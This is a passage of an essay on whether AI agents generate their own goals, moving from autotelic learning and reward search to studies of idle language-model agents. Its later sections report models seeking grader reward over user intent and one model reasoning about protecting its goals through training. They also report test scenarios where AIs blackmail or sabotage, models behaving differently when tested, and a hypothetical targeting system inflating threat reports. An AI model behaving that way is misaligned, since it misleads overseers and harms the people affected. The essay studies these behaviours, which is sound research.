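If generating a goal means coming to have it because of one's own motivations, as it does for Luck and d'Inverno, an agent can generate a goal by choosing it from a list. A diner who orders soup from a menu did not invent soup, but she has the goal of eating it because she is hungry and likes soup, not because someone told her to order it. Covrigaru and Lindsay required no more than this when they counted a choice between television and the cinema as autonomous.

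The number of goals available to a system still matters. A designer who links a robot's hunger to the single goal of charging has already decided what the robot will do when hungry. The objection that built systems only select goals is therefore strongest against systems with few possible goals.

### Four ways to come by a goal

The household robot motivated by tidiness and curiosity could come by a goal in any of four ways:

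- It could select the goal from a fixed store, such as a list that includes "cups in the cupboard".
- It could choose a point in a designed goal space. If its designers define a goal as any position for any cup, the robot can pick a spot on a shelf that none of them had in mind.
- It could recombine goals it knows. From "wash the cups", "stack the cups" and "wash the toys", it could compose "stack the toys".
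- It could extend the goal space. If its goals can describe only the positions of objects, and it comes to want a quiet house, it has acquired a new kind of goal.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, distinguish between design constraints that determine the content of a robot's behaviour and those that determine only its form. A fixed store determines content, since every goal the robot will ever have is already in it. A general rule for finding goals leaves the content open.

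*La VIDA* describes an agent that clearly selects its goals rather than inventing them. Its example is a home robot called Alfred, stranded on an unfamiliar island where there are no floors to vacuum. Alfred scores the goals in its library by their usefulness and by how well they fit its motivations. In tests, the agent achieved more useful goals with its motivations than without them. But the designer wrote the library and gave each goal its usefulness score, so Alfred can take up a goal it has never pursued but not one the designer left out.

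In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five language models in an alchemy game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe. The people received no extra pay for learning recipes. They explored gradually, and their approaches varied. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or performed poorly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. The models dated mainly from 2025, so newer ones may choose differently. The human results show that people can be curious in different ways even when someone else has written all the options.

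### How an autotelic agent chooses

An autotelic agent is a learning system that represents, chooses and pursues its own goals, and rewards itself for reaching them. The reward is a number that the system learns to increase by trial and error. The agent samples a goal, attempts it, checks whether it succeeded and adjusts its behaviour. It also updates its estimate of how good it is at that goal, and when choosing again it favours the goals on which its ability is changing fastest.

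The usual measure of this change is learning progress. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it for a goal g as

LP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|,

where C_now is the agent's estimated chance of achieving the goal and C_before is its estimate from some time earlier. Taking the absolute value means that the agent also returns to skills it is losing.

Suppose the household robot is practising four goals. It picks one at random a fifth of the time, and otherwise chooses in proportion to its learning progress on each.

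| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Learning progress | Chance of choosing it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 95% | 95% | 0 | 5% |
| Fold a towel | 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 69% |
| Stack plates | 60% | 55% | 0.05 | 21% |
| Catch a fly | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |

The robot mostly folds towels. It has little reason to practise closing drawers, which it can already do, or catching flies, at which it is not improving. Once it folds towels reliably, its progress there will fall to zero and it will turn to something else. The random choices let it discover whether it has since become able to catch flies.

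*MAGELLAN* addresses a practical difficulty with this method, since an agent with thousands of goals cannot keep testing itself on all of them. Gaven and colleagues had a small language model learn to predict its own success, so that practising one goal also changed its estimates for similar ones. They tested it in Little-Zoo, a text-based simulated world where the agent can pick things up and grow plants and animals. To grow a lion, the agent must use water to grow a plant, feed the plant to a herbivore and then feed the herbivore to the lion.

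The agent chose from 25,000 goals. Four-fifths were impossible, usually because a necessary object was missing, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. Over 500,000 attempts, *MAGELLAN* was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without experts grouping the goals beforehand. A method that had the experts' groups learned faster, because it could set aside the impossible goals as a group.

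This is strong evidence that learning progress can guide an agent through a very large set of goals. However, *MAGELLAN* selects from a fixed set and does not add to it, although its estimates extend to goals outside that set. The experimenters wrote the instructions, supplied the test of success and drew the 25,000 goals from about 20 million possible combinations of instruction and scene. To test how the agent coped with new goals, they replaced the old ones themselves.

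*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests a variant that measures progress after the agent has had a chance to adapt to each task. This would change which goals look promising but not where they come from.

Robots that learn to reach by picking their own targets choose them from a goal space that a designer has already defined as positions of the hand. Rolf and Asada (2014) point out in *Where do goals come from?* that such robots can set themselves practice goals but cannot determine which variable to control.

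Learning progress fits Luck and d'Inverno's strict idea of a motivation better than their factory robot's hunger does. Like greed, it ranks possible goals without specifying an end state. An autotelic agent is therefore autonomous by their definition, even if it selects every goal from a list.

van Lier and colleagues describe the same design less generously, as assigning a robot the "meta-task" of learning as much as possible. They reserve the setting of final goals for human or full autonomy. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise grants that such methods loosen the designer's hold on what counts as success, but denies that the standard arises from the agent's own organisation. These are objections to designed motivations, and they would apply just as much if the agent invented all its goals.

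An agent with a fixed repertoire can also explore in a lifelike way. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated fruit flies using 20 methods that reward things like curiosity and competence, with no external reward. The simulated flies chose among fixed, ready-made movements. One method closely reproduced how individual real flies differ in the way they explore.

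### Searching for a reward

Somebody has to choose the reward that drives a learning agent. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found that the obvious choice, rewarding whatever the designer wants the agent to achieve, can be a poor one. Their simulated animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its score was the number of steps in its life at which it was not hungry. Drinking did not itself add to the score, but the animal could not eat while it was thirsty.

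Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. In the best one, a hungry animal received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Relief from thirst was therefore worth 0.04, although it added nothing to the score. Thirst was penalised in every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one. Larger penalties for thirst did worse because the animals drank too much and ate too rarely.

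In a second experiment, the animals could find food only by opening boxes, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of their lives, which was half their lifespan. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening the boxes anyway. The animals learned to open boxes while they were still empty, which an observer might well have called curiosity, and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared.

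The animal drinks because its reward function makes relief from thirst rewarding in itself, not because drinking helps it eat. Like human hunger, this motivation serves no further goal, though it exists because it was useful. The experiments also show that an agent's motivations may differ from its designers' measure of success, even when that measure determined which motivations survived.

But Singh and colleagues wrote the list of reward functions and tried them all, so the search selected from a fixed set and invented nothing. It selected motivations rather than goals, and no animal changed its own reward. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation without this central selection. Its animals inherit reward functions from their parents, and their births and deaths depend on their age and energy.

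Newer methods do without the list. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes Eureka, in which a language model writes reward functions as computer code, tests each one by training a robot with it, and then revises the code. This produced the first simulated robot hand of its type to spin a pen. Eureka can write rewards that no engineer thought of, but people still chose the goal of spinning a pen.

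### Composing goals in language

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes IMAGINE, an agent that composes goals nobody has given it. The agent controls a hand in a simple two-dimensional world of animals, plants, furniture and supplies. After each attempt, a simulated partner describes what the agent has achieved, and the agent stores the descriptions as possible goals. It also learns to judge for itself whether it has reached a goal.

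The agent makes new goals by swapping words. If it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", although its partner has never mentioned growing a plant.

Colas and colleagues had the partner leave some of the world's 256 achievable goals undescribed, so that they could test the agents on them. Agents that imagined goals succeeded at the undescribed goals 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that did not. Practising random strings of words brought no such improvement, so it mattered that many of the imagined goals made sense.

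The agents' treatment of plants shows how an imagined goal can change behaviour. At first they brought plants food and water equally often, because both make animals grow. Only water makes plants grow, and the agents brought it more often once they had imagined growing plants and begun to practise it. They also tried to grow furniture, which is impossible. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child feeding a doll.

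IMAGINE recombines goals rather than selecting them, but its designers chose the three verbs ("go", "grasp" and "grow"), the grammar and the rule for swapping words. Every word in the test goals also appeared in the partner's descriptions, and the partner arranged each scene to contain the objects the agent needed. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) credits IMAGINE with creative goals its partner did not mention, but notes that its sentences are simplified and that the partner's descriptions steer its exploration. Still, the agent did not need constant teaching. Agents that imagined goals and had a partner for only the first tenth of training did better than agents that had a partner throughout but did not imagine goals.

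Recent agents can form goals from far more than three verbs. The robot agent in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) proposes practice goals before anybody has specified a task, pursues them by writing programs and saves the successful programs as reusable skills. Its later programs can build on these skills, so the range of goals it can achieve grows with practice. Language-model agents can also set themselves challenges when they have no assigned task, as they did on a simulated island in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). But these agents still mostly describe their goals in words and concepts that they already had.

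### The games people invent

People often set themselves goals that no list would contain. One man decided to park in every space of a supermarket's car park, a case mentioned in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024). To study such inventiveness, the researchers showed people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to make up a game for one player. They collected 98 games and translated each into a short program that scores a record of a player's actions. One game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything.

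Much of this invention was recombination. Davidson and colleagues found 126 distinct structures in the programs, ignoring which objects they involved. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, but half of the 126 appeared only once. The games also relied on common sense about objects, since people threw balls and stacked blocks but nobody proposed stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that writes new games by altering and recombining programs, guided by a learned score for how human-like a game is. Another 100 people rated the results. Games of the same general type as some human game did not score significantly differently from the human ones on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity, but the raters agreed rather little with one another, which makes real differences harder to detect. The model did less well on types of game that no participant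 had invented, which scored about 1.4 points lower than human games for human-likeness on a five-point scale.

The more telling difference is that the model could write programs only in the language the researchers had built, whereas the participants were not confined to that goal space. Davidson and colleagues started from an existing language for describing planning problems and had to extend it because people's games contained elements it could not easily express. They also left out two games as too complex, one of which referred to the controls of the experiment itself. Even so, the participants may have been recombining ideas they already had rather than extending their own goal spaces.

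The participants also invented their games because the researchers asked and paid them to, much as a professional game designer does for an employer. People can therefore invent original goals to meet someone else's request. They can also have unoriginal goals that are entirely their own, such as eating lunch when hungry. In Luck and d'Inverno's theory, autonomy depends only on whether the goal comes from the agent's own motivations. The ability to invent goals affects the range of goals those motivations can lead to.

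### Extrapolating goals from values

Rolf and Asada offer one account of how an agent could acquire goals without starting from any. They treat goals as abstractions of rewards, and show that any reward function can take the form

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e(c) + e′(a).

Here c is the situation and a is the action. The function h picks out a goal from the situation, f gives the relevant effect of the action, and the reward rises as h(c) and f(a) get closer. Of the last two terms, the first depends only on the situation and the second only on the action. For a robot reaching for a cup, h(c) would be the position of the cup and f(a) the position of the hand.

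An agent can learn h and f from its rewards, so nobody has to tell it which variable its goals concern. In one experiment, a system whose rewards related only to what was visually striking learned to represent objects as things to reach and its own hand as the thing to move towards them. This system did more than choose a point in a designed goal space, because it worked out the space itself. However, Rolf and Asada hold that a goal only describes a desire that the reward already determines. On this view, the system has only found a new way to represent what its reward function already favours. The method also works for every reward function, even an arbitrary one, so finding such goals in a system is little evidence that it is autonomous.

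Rolf and Crook (2016), in *What If*, propose how a robot could create goals that exceed both its programming and its experience. They note that a planner's subgoals stay within its design because a designer chose the goal they serve. Their robot would instead have a value function, which estimates how good any state of the world would be. Its basic motivators would include avoiding pain, sustaining itself, empathy, obedience and the need for social acceptance. The robot would use the value function to predict which states would be best, including states it had never been in, and adopt one as a goal. For example, a household robot that has run out of tasks might predict that a cake would make its owner happy, and decide to bake one.

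Under the proposal, a few fixed motivations could lead to goals that nobody listed, so the agent doesn't need a goal base. New goals also stay connected to what the agent cares about, unlike randomly generated ones. But the robot can value a cake it has never seen only if its description of the world can represent cakes. Unless it can also learn new ways to describe the world, it is still selecting from a space of possible goals that its designers defined, however large.

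Extrapolation is also least reliable where the robot has no experience. Suppose it considers a thousand untried states that all have a true value of 5, and its estimates are wrong by up to 3 in either direction. The state it rates highest will probably score close to 8, so the robot will pick it largely because of the error. Testing the goal against the same value function would not reveal the mistake. Rolf and Crook recognise the danger of bad predictions. In their example, a robot might notice that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner, and injure or kill the dog to silence it. They did not build such a robot and do not argue that anyone should.

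New goals might also come from conflict between old ones. *Creating Complex Goals*, a forum post about a 2025 preprint by Muraven, gives the example of an infant who wants both to be near a caregiver and to explore. The infant discovers that a smile from across the room partly satisfies the need for closeness without preventing exploration, and seeking smiles then becomes a goal itself. This would explain how a means can turn into an end, but it too is a proposal without a working system.

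| System or proposal | How it comes by goals | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| *La VIDA* | Selects from a store | The goal library and each goal's usefulness |
| *MAGELLAN*, by Gaven and colleagues | Selects from a store of 25,000 | The instructions, scenes and test of success |
| Reaching robots with self-chosen targets | Choose a point in a designed space | The variable to control |
| Rolf and Asada | Learns a goal space from rewards | The reward function |
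| IMAGINE, by Colas and colleagues | Recombines known goals | The vocabulary, grammar and word-swapping rule |
| Game-writing model by Davidson and colleagues | Recombines parts of programs | The programming language and the features it scores |
| *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* | Composes practice goals and saves skills | The basic functions for sensing and movement |
| Rolf and Crook (not built) | Extrapolates from values | The basic motivators |

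### What would count as extending the goal space

None of the built systems in the table clearly extends its own goal space, although Rolf and Asada's comes close by learning one. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents for scientific discovery. They generate subgoals, and some choose experiments by what they expect to learn, but none fully formulates its own problems. The paper argues that an agent should propose its own measure of success, benchmark or problem domain, and refine it based on its own predictions. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) similarly contrasts adding a reward for curiosity, which researchers know how to do, with an agent that reframes its task to make it more enjoyable.

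The household robot's goal of a quiet house could test whether built systems invent goals or only select them. Before the robot starts work, an engineer records every goal its program can express, all of which concern the positions of objects. The robot has a microphone, but nothing in its program connects sound to any goal. After some months with the family, it begins closing doors during the baby's naps and running the washing machine at other times.

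The engineer should first look inside the robot for a new test of success that distinguishes a quiet house from a noisy one and that no combination of positions could replace. Disabling that test should stop the robot from closing doors to keep the house quiet, but leave its tidying unchanged. The engineer would also have to establish that nobody had asked for quiet and that quiet did not merely serve one of the robot's existing goals. If copies of the robot in other homes developed different new goals, it would be harder to argue that the designers had unknowingly built in a preference for quiet.

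This test does not work for a robot that states its goals in English, because it could express "a quiet house" from the start. Almost any goal can be stated by combining English words, so a new kind of goal would look like a recombination of old parts. A better test for such a robot is whether it has learned to make a distinction that it previously could not. Before and after those months, the engineer could play it recordings of the house and check whether it had learned to tell which sounds wake the baby. If it had worked out that distinction for itself and then made a goal of it, its range of possible goals would have grown without any change in its vocabulary.

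## Whether language-model agents have motivations, and who sets them

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, reads the result and chooses again. People mostly use these programs as server agents. Masumori (2026), in *OpenLife*, calls the work of today's coding agents "sophisticated automation, not autonomy", because people define the tasks and evaluate the results. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) rates its own agents low on a scale of autonomy, because they could handle sub-tasks such as managing files but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

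These judgements concern the work that people give to agents. They do not settle whether agents have motivations, because someone who follows orders all day may have motivations they get no chance to act on. A better test is to stop giving orders and see whether the agent finds something to do.

Developers can easily leave an agent with a standing order by accident. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that started work once its user had been away for more than half an hour. It chose and carried out tasks without further instruction, but it chose them from built-in routines for checking and improving the system, within limits its developers had set. In effect, they had given it a standing order for idle periods.

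### What would count as evidence

An agent with a motivation should form some goals that nobody asked for. Goals of the same kind should recur even when the prompt, tools and surroundings change, because a motivation outlasts the goals it produces. Changing the motivation without changing the instructions should also change the goals.

Suppose an idle agent writes an essay about ants. This is weak evidence that it is interested in ants, since it may have had to write about something. The evidence would be better if the agent also turned to ants when it was idle in a spreadsheet or a chat room. If retraining then weakened the interest and the agent stopped choosing ants in all these settings, that would be strong evidence that a standing disposition had been producing the goals. The interest might still be derivative, for example if the agent had learned that people praise essays about ants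 and wrote them for the praise.

### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time three times each without giving them a task. Each run had ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note that it received at the start of the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. It could not run code or act on anything outside the experiment.

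All 18 agents found something to do. Some took on projects, some ran experiments on themselves, and others philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent began with ant colonies, which find good routes by following scent trails. It thought of adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes, turned the idea into an algorithm and wrote a program to test it. Since it could not run the program, it traced through the steps and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong and redesigned the experiment. An Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship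 once all its planks have been replaced, and applied the puzzle to itself.

The agents' behavior depended strongly on the model. Two runs of the same model followed the same pattern in 11 of the 18 pairs, compared with 37 of the 135 pairs of runs by different models. This is some evidence of stable dispositions, but Szeider set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, between 0 and 0.2, and repeated runs tend to be alike at such low settings. Every run also used the same basic prompt and tools. The results therefore show that some models respond consistently to one situation, but not that they would show the same interests in another.

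Asking the agents about themselves would be simpler but unreliable. Szeider had all six models rate each agent's conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings of the same agent's history could range from 1 to 9, depending on the model doing the rating. If models disagree this much about experience, their reports of what they want also deserve little trust.

In a larger study, *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) put ten models in different simulated public-service workplaces, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing and a city allocating a budget. Each workplace was a set of files containing unfinished work, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data. Nothing changed unless the agent changed it. In each of 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, the agent received one of three open-ended prompts, such as "Do what you want."

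The agents read the workplace records in 96.9% of these runs, but in 80.3% they wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. They produced something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the prompt told them to write a summary, they produced something in 86% of runs.

Many agents noticed the unfinished work but left it alone. Together, nine of the ten models mentioned at least one of the problems in 72% of their open-ended runs but worked on one in only 4.3%. Across all ten models, agents said in about a third of the runs that they needed an instruction. One would expect this from a server agent with no current task. But the agents could not ask anyone a question, so the study counted a run as inactive even if the agent would have asked for work.

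Kozachek and Srivastava compared these results with 750 open-ended runs of the same models in a nearly empty workspace. The models produced something in 16% of those runs, which is not significantly different from the earlier rate. They also ranked similarly by how often they produced something, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models' behavior therefore recurred to some extent across settings, which Szeider's study could not show.

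However, a recurring disposition need not be a motivation. The most productive model, Apertus-8B, produced something in 98.7% of its runs in the empty workspace and 90% of its public-service runs. In about half of its public-service runs, it wrote only filler, such as a nearly empty file with a generic name. A disposition to create files regardless of the situation is more like a habit than an interest.

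Neither study found much sign of a drive for power or self-preservation. None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its run ended, although they had few ways to do so. Kozachek and Srivastava's agents tested the limits of their environment in fewer than one turn per run on average, and did so 60% less often when there were records to read.

Most of the ten models were small or already old by late 2026, so newer agents may be less idle. Kozachek and Srivastava tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only one prompt, an instruction to look at the files and see what needed doing. With that prompt, it worked on one of the problems in 87% of its runs, compared with 3.1% of the other models' runs. However, it wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs.

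Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. It kept up an investigation in every run with Szeider's set-up, but produced something in only 32% of its open-ended runs in the public-service workplaces. The studies counted different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast raises the possibility that the set-up supplied much of the apparent initiative.

### Goals from the prompt and from human writing

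Szeider's prompt told the agents that they were designed for "continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. An agent with no motivations could have treated this as an order to explore, and the automatic restart after each cycle kept it from stopping. The operator sometimes gave further direction. When a Gemini agent tried to find out its purpose, the operator told it that the purpose was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

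Other systems are more openly designed to direct themselves. Cloos and colleagues note that *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a 2025 study by Nachkov and colleagues, made proposing tasks an explicit stage of the agent's program. In a simulated society called Project Sid, agents generated local goals, but within personality traits and community objectives that people had supplied.

An agent's earlier actions can also lead it to keep acting when it has no usable task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes experiments that replaced the agent's task with the meaningless string "xxxx" but left its history, surroundings and available actions unchanged. The experiments covered 400 situations from simulated household, science and shopping tasks, with ten responses from each model in each situation. Agents could carry on regardless, and some did so even after acknowledging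 that the task was missing. An agent that has just picked up a dirty plate might take it to the sink because that is what usually comes next, whatever its original task was.

The other likely source is human writing. Language models learn by predicting text, and Szeider considers this training the most plausible explanation of the agents' behaviour. Writers have often imagined an AI that wonders about its own nature, so a model given unlimited freedom may produce similar text. The agents' overlapping interests fit this explanation. The o3, Gemini and Opus agents that Szeider describes in detail came from three companies, yet all took up the subject of emergence.

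Motivations can come from imitation. Children pick up many interests by copying other people, and some of those interests last a lifetime. But a copied disposition may belong only to a role, as when an actor who plays a miser is generous at home. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, found signs of this when they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If changing the name changes what the model pursues, any motivation it has depends on the character it is playing.

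### Tests of reward-seeking

Stronger evidence of standing dispositions comes from reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers want the model to learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model late in its training. The model answered 4 when the user wanted a random odd number but stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones.

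A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that graders prefer a certain programming style and that the model's developers prefer the opposite style. The second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

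grader gap = (first copy's rate of using the style) − (second copy's rate).

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies followed the developers instead, the gap would be negative. If the model simply liked the style, both copies would use it equally often, and the gap would be zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. The gaps stayed small when the documents involved a conflict between other authorities, such as users and developers, so training had not made the model more obedient in general.

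Beliefs about the grader also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it would need to finish its task. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty, rather than finishing the task, strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise. It had much less effect on the early version.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose dispositions they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat its graders. On one programming style, this version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

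These results are good evidence that reward-seeking is a standing disposition. It influences both programming style and honesty, can override what users or developers want, and grows stronger with certain kinds of training. But the models in these experiments already had tasks, and reward-seeking affected how they carried them out. It therefore resembles what Munroe called a constraint motivation, such as a concern about cost, more than the hunger that gives a robot the goal of charging.

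The tests also don't establish whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it wants approval only to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. The desire for approval would then be derivative, and Luck and d'Inverno would have to look for the motivation behind it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

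Reward-seeking also complicates the objection that a machine's motivations are really its designer's. OpenAI's developers built the process that produced this disposition, but they wanted the model to do what they intended, not whatever the grader rewarded. In this respect, the disposition resembles an unwelcome trait in a bred animal more than the factory robot's drive to fit tyres, which its owner wanted.

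Another finding comes closer to a goal that nobody assigned. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that in routine tests the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. It sometimes considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests did not mention training or future models, and Højmark and Newman had not tried to elicit the reasoning.

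According to the finality argument, agents will protect their goals in this way. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training would leave those goals intact. In their examples, however, GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. If it protected them only for that reason, then protecting them was a subgoal of serving the developers.

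Written reasoning is also weak evidence of what drives a model, because it often does not match the final action, as Højmark and colleagues point out. Their contrastive method could be a better test. Researchers could teach two copies of GLM-5.3 opposite beliefs about whether developers will train future models on its answers, and see whether the copies behave differently. They could then vary what the copies believe the developers want, to see whether the model protects its goals even against the developers' wishes.

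### Guiding agents by choosing their motivations

Luck and colleagues define autonomy to exclude outside control, so designers have to guide an autonomous agent through its motivations. A designer can write down the factory robot's three motivations and their strengths, but can't do the same for a language model, because its dispositions depend on billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers instead have to choose the training material and then check how the model behaves.

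Kutasov and colleagues tested how well this works by giving models fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In one experiment, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced similar dilemmas and did not misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its actions in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

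They then tried training on material much less like the test. A person facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the AI gave a careful answer that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. This training reduced misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to nearly zero. Training on dilemmas like those in the test took about 28 times as much text to achieve a similar reduction, and did not carry over as well to a broader audit of the model's behaviour.

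The result depended on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

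If learning to give good advice makes a model act better, then training must have changed something that affects both activities. A changed motivation would explain this, since a motivation can influence many goals. But the model may instead have learned what kind of character Claude is and become better at playing the part, which can have the same effect on behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so the training had not made them fully identify with the character.

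These tests also mainly measured whether models refrained from doing harm, so they provide less evidence about what the models would choose to do. Researchers could learn more by observing what a model does without a task, before and after such training. If a model that had learned to give ethical advice then began looking for people to help in several different settings, that would be much stronger evidence of a new motivation.

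In December 2026, another Anthropic researcher gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some kinds of training generalize much better than others. They did not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat its graders.

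If training changes a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts, it has probably taught the model habits rather than given it a motivation. Similarly, someone who tells the truth only on tax forms is not motivated by honesty. The model may still have other motivations that the training did not affect, and these could determine what it does in unfamiliar situations.

Developers have trouble telling which of these has happened. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls its tests proxies, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, though not always better. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than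 earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey's team therefore works on ways to monitor what happens inside the model.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests a fallback for when flawed training is likely to produce some unwanted motivation. Developers could try to make that motivation a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking, which might reduce the chance of a worse one, such as a drive for long-term power. This is a modest version of guiding an agent through its motivations, since developers would prefer the agent not to have the motivation they choose.

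Luck and colleagues were right that choosing motivations can guide an agent, but their claim about control depends too much on a definition. A designer who could set an agent's motivations exactly, and change them at any time, would control its goals almost as fully as someone giving it orders. Developers do not have that much control over language models because training is imprecise. This practical limit applies whether or not the models are autonomous, and better methods could reduce it.

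### The warning about weapons

The studies of language models give some support to Luck and colleagues' warning about autonomous agents in tanks and missiles, though none of the studies involved weapons. War puts machines in situations their training did not cover, where chosen motivations are least reliable. Kutasov and colleagues brought misbehaviour close to zero in their tests, but they could not rule out other situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

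The tests of reward-seeking suggest that the warning should also cover some agents that never produce their own goals. Suppose developers train a targeting system with a grader that rewards it for every threat it reports destroying. The system attacks only when and where a commander orders it to. But if it has learned to seek the reward, it may classify a doubtful vehicle as a threat. A ban on weapons that generate their own missions would not cover this system.
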